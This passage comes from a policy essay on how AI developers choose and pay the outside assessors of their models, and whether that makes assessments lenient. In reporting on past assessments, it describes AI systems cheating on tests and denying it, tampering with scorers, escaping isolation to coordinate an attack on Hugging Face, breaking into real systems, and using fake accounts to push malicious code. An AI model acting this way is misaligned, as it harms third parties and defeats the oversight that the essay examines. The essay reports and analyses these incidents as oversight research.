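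Finally, companies that can no longer influence auditors by threatening to leave may try to influence the assigning body instead. Software can make the draw fair, but officials still decide who is on the list, how much to pay, how often to back-check and whether to act on a bad report. As domain-name arbitration showed, whoever controls the list can favour one side without interfering in any particular case. Duflo and colleagues add that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than their two-year trial.

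Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi legal think tank told Mongabay-India that unless the national agency is independent, it "risks becoming pliant to industry or government pressures". The National Productivity Council belongs to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, and the environment ministry can withdraw the council's role at any time. The state pollution boards also face a conflict, because several of them get their largest share of income from issuing the permits that plants need to operate.

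## What do AI assessments so far show about leniency?

Nobody has checked an AI safety assessment the way a second team in Gujarat could check an audit, by measuring the same chimney within two weeks. The direct evidence on leniency therefore consists of individual reports and what the assessors disclosed about their terms.

These reports contain a good deal of criticism that must have been unwelcome to the developers. The developers' influence is clearer in which questions the assessors could investigate and how much of the evidence they could publish. Most of the examples involve METR, partly because it now states what a developer could veto or redact.

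### Criticism of companies that gave access

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February it had rated that risk very low, so Anthropic raised its own estimate before METR published a review.

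In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

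An assessor trying to please its client would be unlikely to have written that. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after hearing its comments, none of them to their conclusions. But they endorsed the rating Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic didn't use its veto here, but if a developer did veto a harsh review, the public would probably never learn that the review existed.

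In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR kept that verdict in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, even after taking into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In November METR questioned how Anthropic had described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's own research. The public version of the August report said that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to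 calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about the July models.

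The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's criticism was therefore about wording that made Anthropic look more certain than it was. Only someone who had read both versions of the report could have made that criticism.

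Government assessors have published unwelcome findings too. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that most did not admit it when asked. In August the institute published a report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

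Anthropic and the institute then each investigated the model's behaviour and published their findings on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Improved training could explain it, but so could the models' awareness that they were being tested. Neither party was neutral, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on. But their disagreement shows that well-informed investigators can interpret the same behaviour differently, so a favourable interpretation is not by itself a sign of leniency.

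Even preparing for an assessor can reveal problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts their first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The same outside evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, so assessors can cause harm through carelessness as well as leniency.

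### Control over scope, access and evidence

Anthropic gave METR far more access for the November study of research speed than for the October review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

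METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

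Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor could learn a lot from seeing which research methods were working. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent assessor might have reached a different estimate from the same files. Readers can't judge how different that estimate might have been.

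METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not reacting to a bad result, but it knew its own figures and could have foreseen roughly what METR would find.

OpenAI set the limits of another investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board, and how 700 of them joined the attack.

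OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, once after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and again after they described the data as incomplete. It provided more data each time. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

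OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe accurately what the agents did without judging whether OpenAI should have prevented it or had fixed the problem. Those questions probably matter more to a reader who wants to know how well the company manages such risks.

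The clearest admission that an assessor withheld something comes from a METR pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

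The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could redact its own confidential information. A company could also leave without any announcement until it approved what METR would disclose about it, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

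Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But if METR dropped weak claims that made a company look bad and kept equally weak ones that made it look good, the report would be somewhat lenient even though every remaining sentence was true.

When assessors have little access, they may have to rely on the developer for reassurance. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an online interface. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

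METR's assessment of GPT-5 in 2025 had a similar weakness. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. According to Sato, the passages METR removed from the published report included details of that checklist, so readers were missing part of the reason for METR's confidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay appeared in September, before METR published its most critical reviews, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic.

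In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover friendships or future jobs. During the November study, a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed this and noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

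### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can gain from shopping for benchmark scores even when nobody judges its model leniently. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by the visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high through luck alone.

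The site's operators replied that private testing was open to every developer and that they had announced the policy long before. They also argued that the variants really did differ, so a developer that picked the best one had found a better model and not just a luckier score. That is partly right, and new votes after a release should gradually remove the effect of luck, but only if the developer releases the model that earned the score.

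Meta had advertised a high ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked far lower when the site tested it, and the site's operators tightened their rules. Both sides in the dispute had commercial interests. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the operators have since formed a company that sells evaluations to developers.

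The dispute over FrontierMath shows how hidden funding can damage trust in a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced this set of mathematics problems in November 2024. The problems were hard enough to occupy professional mathematicians for hours or days. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

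Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on the right to tell contributors earlier. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and it prepared a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. It now describes OpenAI's ownership and access when it presents the benchmark. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below what OpenAI, its funder, had announced. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. Even so, an organisation catering to OpenAI would have had little reason to publish the lower score.

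### What happened when New York required audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in either of them or have helped develop the tool.

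The city's rules require the auditor to divide the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. This prescribed calculation leaves auditors much less room for leniency than an open-ended judgement about risk would. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result must publish it but can keep using the tool. Employers also have a great deal of discretion because they decide whether the law covers their software.

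Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits for only 18. Many of the others may not have used the kind of hiring software the law covers. Some may have run an audit, disliked the result and decided that the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so the published ratios reveal little about how hiring software generally treats people.

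The city relied mostly on public complaints to find violations, and it received two in the first two years. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The state's review is the closest thing to a back-check in the record of AI audits, but it tested the regulator's work, not whether the private auditors had calculated the ratios honestly.

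### Assessments that no developer commissioned

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. According to the tracker, Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result. A developer therefore can't suppress a bad score by refusing permission.

One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google seems unlikely to have commissioned that result for publication.

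Gray Swan has some ties to AI developers, however. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 cited a security test that Gray Swan had developed and run. Gray Swan's tracker credits Meta on the cheating test, and it includes results for a model labelled with the name Cygnet, which is a Gray Swan product. Gray Swan has tested 147 models in its public competitions, while the tracker has reports on 78. Older or unreleased models could account for the difference, but the promise to publish every result may not cover everything Gray Swan tests.

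The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that these models do cheat less. To test whether commercial ties influenced the results, someone could check whether Gray Swan's clients rank higher on its tests than on similar tests by an unconnected organisation. That would require a list of clients. It would also require independent tests of the same models, since Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them.

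Gray Swan can measure how a released model behaves, but unlike METR, it cannot read a company's internal risk report or find out how employees use a model the company never releases.

### What is missing from the record

Assessors used to disclose very little about their access, resources, selection and pay. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on how fully they described various aspects of the work. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on selection and pay. The scores measure disclosure, not quality. METR's 2026 reports are much more open about payment, access and redactions.

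There is no count of abandoned assessments, and no case in which two outside assessors examined the same model with the same access and reported separately. The closest case is the investigation of Mythos 5, but one of its two investigators was the developer.

Outcomes so far are little help in judging whether assessors have been lenient. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't confirm that an assessor was right to call the risk low. If ten models each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which few people would call low, there would still be about a 90% chance that none did. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are more informative, but there have been too few to check an assessor's record against them, as researchers have checked credit ratings against defaults.

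METR's reviews of Anthropic are the only published series long enough to check for changes in leniency over time, and they became more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, although it wanted more analysis. By the autumn, it called another report far from adequate and disputed Anthropic's description of its progress. Anthropic also gave METR more access after an unfavourable verdict in May, whereas a company seeking leniency would have been more likely to choose another assessor.

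This counts against simple capture, but it can't show that METR's standard stayed the same. The models became more capable and METR saw more of the evidence, so even an assessor that was gradually becoming more lenient might have found more to criticise. Private comments also make the series harder to interpret. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts in advance, and both the report and the review changed before publication. A mild review after such an exchange might mean the assessor was lenient, or that the developer had already fixed the worst problems.

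It is even harder to tell from the record whether developers are gradually moving to more lenient assessors, because each assessor's reports could remain as strict as before. Anthropic now also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says it is in early discussions with several other organisations. Outsiders could begin to detect such a shift if developers published each year which assessors they invited, which they stopped inviting and what those they dropped had last reported.

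## How closely does AI assessment resemble these two markets?

AI developers choose their assessors much as trademark owners choose arbitrators and bond issuers choose rating agencies. AI assessment shares only some of the other features that affected how lenient assessors became in those two markets.

| Feature | Domain-name arbitration | Credit ratings | AI safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
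| Who chooses the assessor? | The complainant | Usually the issuer | The developer |
| Can an opponent object? | The respondent can argue and pay for a larger panel | No, but investors can refuse to buy | No |
| Clients | Thousands, some of them frequent | Thousands for ordinary bonds, a few banks for CDOs | A handful |
| Assessors | Five | Three large agencies and some small ones | A few specialists and government institutes |
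| Do errors come to light? | Rarely | Often, when borrowers default | Some do quickly, others perhaps never |
| Common scale | Win or lose under one policy | Letter grades | None |
| Published decisions | Yes, with reasons | Most grades, but not private ones | Only some, often with redactions |
| Legal benefit of a favourable result | The complainant gets the name | Some investors can hold less capital | Little so far |
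| Do assessors seek profit? | Some do | Yes | Some do, others live on donations or public money |

### A developer faces no opponent

The respondent in a domain-name case can answer the complaint, nominate candidates for a three-member panel and go to court afterwards. Nobody has similar rights in an AI assessment. The people a dangerous model might harm usually don't know about the assessment, so they can't object to a biased assessor or present evidence. AI assessment therefore protects the affected people less than domain-name arbitration does, although the difference is smaller in practice because most respondents never answer the complaint.

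A developer can also choose to have no assessor. A trademark owner has to use one of the approved providers, and many bond issuers would struggle to sell a bond without a rating. This freedom makes it easy for a developer to drop an assessor, but a developer that doesn't need to pass an assessment also has little reason to seek a pass it doesn't deserve.

AI developers also have some reason to want assessors to find problems, because they would suffer if a model caused an accident that a tester could have foreseen. In the other two markets, complainants never want to lose and issuers never want a low grade. Companies already pay outsiders to break into their computer networks, and Brundage and colleagues explain that these testers rank the weaknesses they find and recommend repairs. An AI developer may likewise want a harsh report for its engineers but prefer that the public see a milder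 one.

### A few large clients

METR names five developers with which it has piloted assessments of frontier risk: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An assessor that worked equally for all five would lose a fifth of its work if one left, compared with 0.2% for an assessor with 500 equal clients. AI assessment therefore looks more like the market for rating CDOs, in which a few banks brought most of the business, than the market for rating ordinary bonds.

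Financial auditing shows how a large client can pressure an assessor even when it has many other clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had a lot of income to protect, and its auditors were reviewing arrangements its consultants had helped design. An AI assessor that also sold safety tools to developers could face the same two problems. Apollo Research, which has started to build such tools, expects frontier safety to become a large market and says it would have struggled to meet the demand as a nonprofit.

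At present, though, assessors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and say that assessors have to choose which systems to examine. An assessor with more requests than it can handle loses little income when a client leaves. But an assessor like METR mainly wants access to the most capable models, which only a few companies can provide, so losing one of those companies could still hurt it even if it has plenty of other work.

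The shortage may also not last, because new firms will enter the market if laws or customers begin to demand assessments. In *AI Gatekeepers*, a comparison with financial markets, Langenbucher (2026) warns that specialist newcomers have no established reputation to lose, so they have a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. Accounting and law firms have reputations to lose, but they built those reputations in other kinds of work.

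### How soon would anyone discover a mistake?

Suppose a rating agency gives 1,000 bonds a 1% chance of defaulting within a year when the true figure is 3%. It will expect about 10 defaults and see about 30. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so one bad year might not prove much, but the error will become clear over time.

Suppose assessors say that each of five AI developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the true figure is again 3%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 61% at the assessors' figure and 22% at the true one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the assessors were right, and by then the models they assessed would be long out of date.

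Some mistakes in AI assessment should emerge much sooner than mistakes in credit ratings. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do a certain task, other researchers can test it on the same task the day the company releases the model. If they get it to do the task, the evaluator missed something. Their failure wouldn't prove the evaluator right, because a more skilful tester might still succeed. Developers also change their models after release, so an assessor can often argue that its verdict was correct at the time.

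Incidents are another source of evidence, but the public may not hear about them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody detected Anthropic's break-ins at three outside companies when they happened. Anthropic found them months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is a fair description of failures inside a developer's own systems, where there is no outside victim to notice, but it is too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since the victim's security team had noticed suspicious activity.

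### There is no AAA for AI

AI assessors have no common scale. Brundage and colleagues note that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and often don't state their criteria for passing or failing. In some ways this discourages shopping for a favourable assessor. A bank could ask several agencies for an AAA rating and sell the rated securities to investors who never read the analysis, but an AI developer has no equivalent grade to seek.

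The lack of a scale also makes leniency harder to detect. Researchers could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond because both used similar letter grades, and they could compare arbitration providers because every case had a winner. If one AI assessor calls a risk "low" and another says it found "no evidence" of danger, it is hard to tell which was more lenient. Langenbucher adds that the public tends to assume a certificate covers more than the narrow question the assessor examined.

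Concern for reputation can't keep an assessor careful if nobody can identify it, because it gets no public credit or blame for its work. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind's documents frequently mentioned outside testing but, as of January 2026, did not name the testers. By contrast, WIPO panelists sign and explain each decision, and rating agencies put their names on every public grade.

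### Do missions and donations protect assessors?

Some AI assessors, such as METR and the government institutes, don't need the developers' money, which is the most hopeful difference from credit ratings. Many of their staff care about preventing catastrophes, and other experts read their reports closely. An assessor that wrote something indefensible could lose its standing in a small field.

These protections are real, but they don't remove the need for access. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The protections also don't cover assessors that charge developers, such as Apollo Research. If assessment grows into an industry, more of the work will probably go to firms that depend on fees.

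A favourable assessment also brings little legal benefit so far. In the European Union, developers that follow the code of practice are presumed to comply with the AI Act, and the code asks for external evaluation where they can find a qualified assessor. In the United States, Connecticut has approved a pilot in which certification would help a company defend itself in court. If such benefits become common, more developers will need a favourable assessment whether or not anyone trusts it, just as many bond issuers needed a favourable rating.

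### The case for competing private assessors

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the most developed argument for competition. Gillian Hadfield is a law and AI scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. They start from two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them fast enough. Companies have the knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

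Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed body, but can choose which one and switch later. Later proposals call such bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hadfield and Clark expect these bodies to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a body that fails to achieve the government's outcomes will lose its licence. The prospect of winning clients should also attract more investment in better ways of testing AI than governments or universities can easily match.

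Freedman and Hadfield think a market of private regulators would make oversight easier. A government might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Each regulator would also have a reason to watch its rivals and report any that were cheating to win business. They add that a market would move expertise out of the developers, where most of it is now, and give insurers an independent basis for judging the risk.

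*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Dean Ball wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that a single regulator would tend to add rules and costs over time, while competing bodies could try different methods and specialise, for example in models that anyone can download.

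Ball also has an answer to shopping. If the government revoked a negligent body's licence, all the body's clients would lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body that was attracting reckless clients. Suppose each client of a lax body has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that leads to revocation. A company that is the body's only client has a 2% chance per year of losing its protection, but one that shares the body with four similar companies has a chance of almost 10% per year.

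The older markets offer some support for competition. S&P applied a stricter standard than its established rival when it began rating insurers, and its corporate ratings improved after Egan-Jones began to compete with it. But the safer insurers were willing to pay for strictness in the first case, and investors were willing to pay for it in the second.

### Competition for clients or for accuracy?

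Weil (2026) replies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that "competition yields accuracy only when there is a cost to being wrong". A developer choosing between two licensed bodies would prefer the cheaper or more lenient one. If a model harmed strangers, the body that had approved it might lose some of its reputation but would not pay for the damage.

Supporters of private testing often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL, yet people trust it. Weil explains that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and they lost money if it approved dangerous equipment. It remains reliable because people don't want a toaster that could burn down their house, so manufacturers gain from a strict test. Much of the risk from frontier AI, however, falls on people who neither bought nor used the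 model. By Weil's reasoning, customers should demand honest tests of whether an AI agent will delete their files, but they have less reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers may be too few to support a competitive market, and that private regulators might "skimp on performance" to win clients. They blame the failure of the rating agencies on weak supervision and protection from liability, not on competition itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because competition led S&P and Moody's to depart from their own models in response to each other's leniency, though better supervision might have stopped them.

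The disagreement depends largely on whether a government can measure the quality of an assessor's work. Suppose a careful assessor finds 90% of dangerous flaws and charges $2 million, while a careless one finds 60% and charges $1 million. If the licensing authority can't tell them apart, developers will choose the careless one, and competition will lower standards even if both assessors are honest.

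But suppose the authority hides 20 known flaws in test models and licenses only assessors that find at least 16. The careful assessor would pass about 96% of the time and the careless one about 5%. Price competition would then reward cheaper ways of doing good work, as Hadfield and Clark intend. Such a test also weakens Weil's objection that a government able to police the assessors could do the assessing itself. The authority could grade assessors without knowing how to find unknown flaws, because it would know where it had hidden the test flaws. But it would still need people who could build realistic test models, and an assessor might work harder if it recognised the test.

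Hadfield and Clark's most convincing examples have outcomes that a government can count, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. For the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they propose that an expert group judge whether an assessor's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. The group could use planted flaws to help assess those methods, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable or whether the assessor had missed a new kind of danger. Competition is therefore most likely to help with routine, repeatable tests, and most likely to lower standards in broad judgements about catastrophic risk.

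The threat of revocation has weaknesses too. A body that certified three of the five leading developers might be too important to close, since closing it would expose all three to lawsuits at once. The threat to clients would also be mild if an innocent company could get a new certificate elsewhere within weeks. ICANN already approves arbitration providers and the SEC already recognises rating agencies, but this didn't stop lawyers from shopping for favourable providers or agencies from catering to issuers. Licensing AI assessors would work only if the government were willing to revoke licences.

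Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money. Insurers would then compete to be accurate, at least about losses they could afford to pay. For extreme catastrophes, Weil concedes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal also faces a practical obstacle, because insurers often can't see whether a client has the controls it claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls.

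### What forms would leniency take in AI?

An AI assessor can give a developer much of the benefit of a false pass through an assessment in which every statement is true. A false pass is a poor way to please a developer because most assessments have no agreed pass mark, and outside experts can test some false claims as soon as the model is released. Being caught could destroy a small assessor that depends on its reputation.

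One way a developer can make an assessment less likely to find problems is to narrow its scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious problem in each area, independently of the others. A perfect audit of all four areas would find at least one problem 34% of the time, but a perfect audit of just one would find a problem only 10% of the time. A company that already knew its weak area could leave it out of the audit.

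Limiting access has a similar effect. If testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw each day and need ten working days on average, they will miss it about 74% of the time in a three-day assessment and about 22% of the time in a 15-day one. The developer can impose either limit without the assessor's help, so even an honest assessor can produce a misleadingly favourable result. The assessor can only state the limits clearly or refuse the work.

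Softer wording requires the assessor's cooperation. An assessor that found worrying but ambiguous behaviour could defensibly describe it as a danger or as a subject for further research. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of media criticism may lead developers to hide safety information or lead assessors to soften their conclusions. An assessor's mission and independent funding should help most against softened wording, because the assessor controls the wording.

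Developers can also keep an unwelcome report private. This would especially appeal to a company that wanted the criticism for its own engineers, and the report might still improve safety if the company fixed the problems. But the public would see only the favourable reports, as investors did when issuers hid their worst ratings.

The record so far fits these predictions. Developers have restricted what assessors could investigate and publish, and there is no known case of an assessor inventing a result. This is weak evidence, because outsiders can spot a disclosed limit much more easily than a false result. A better test would record what each assessment left out and check whether later incidents came disproportionately from those areas.

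False passes would become more likely if a law gave developers a valuable benefit for meeting a fixed threshold and those developers could choose among profit-seeking assessors. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under similar conditions, and the readings they reported clustered just below the legal limit.

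## Which rules for choosing AI assessors are proposed, and what supports them?

American AI developers will probably hire outside auditors before any law governs how they choose them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised a White House task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the end of January. None of the dated commitments lets that committee choose the auditor, although American law has made a similar committee responsible for choosing listed companies' financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

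*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stricter plans in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The MONITOR Act would also use IVOs and require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None was law in early December, and this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one.

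| Design | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss? | What does a good result bring? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nothing in law | Voluntary promise |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer; government can revoke the licence | Fewer demands for corrective action | Bill |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, among accredited bodies | Developer | Developer | Protection from lawsuits | Failed |
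| Connecticut's pilot | Developer, among up to five approved IVOs | Developer | Developer | Help in court | Enacted |
| European code of practice | Developer | Developer | Developer | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act | In operation, voluntary |
| Accredited auditors | Developer, on standard terms | Undecided | Undecided | Credibility with customers and insurers | Proposal |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, but the developer can change insurers | Cheaper cover | Proposal |
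| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government, presumably | Government | Permission to deploy | Discussion draft |

### IVOs that developers hire

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed that large developers retain IVOs for "audits and assessments", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

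The July text would require two kinds of assessment. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

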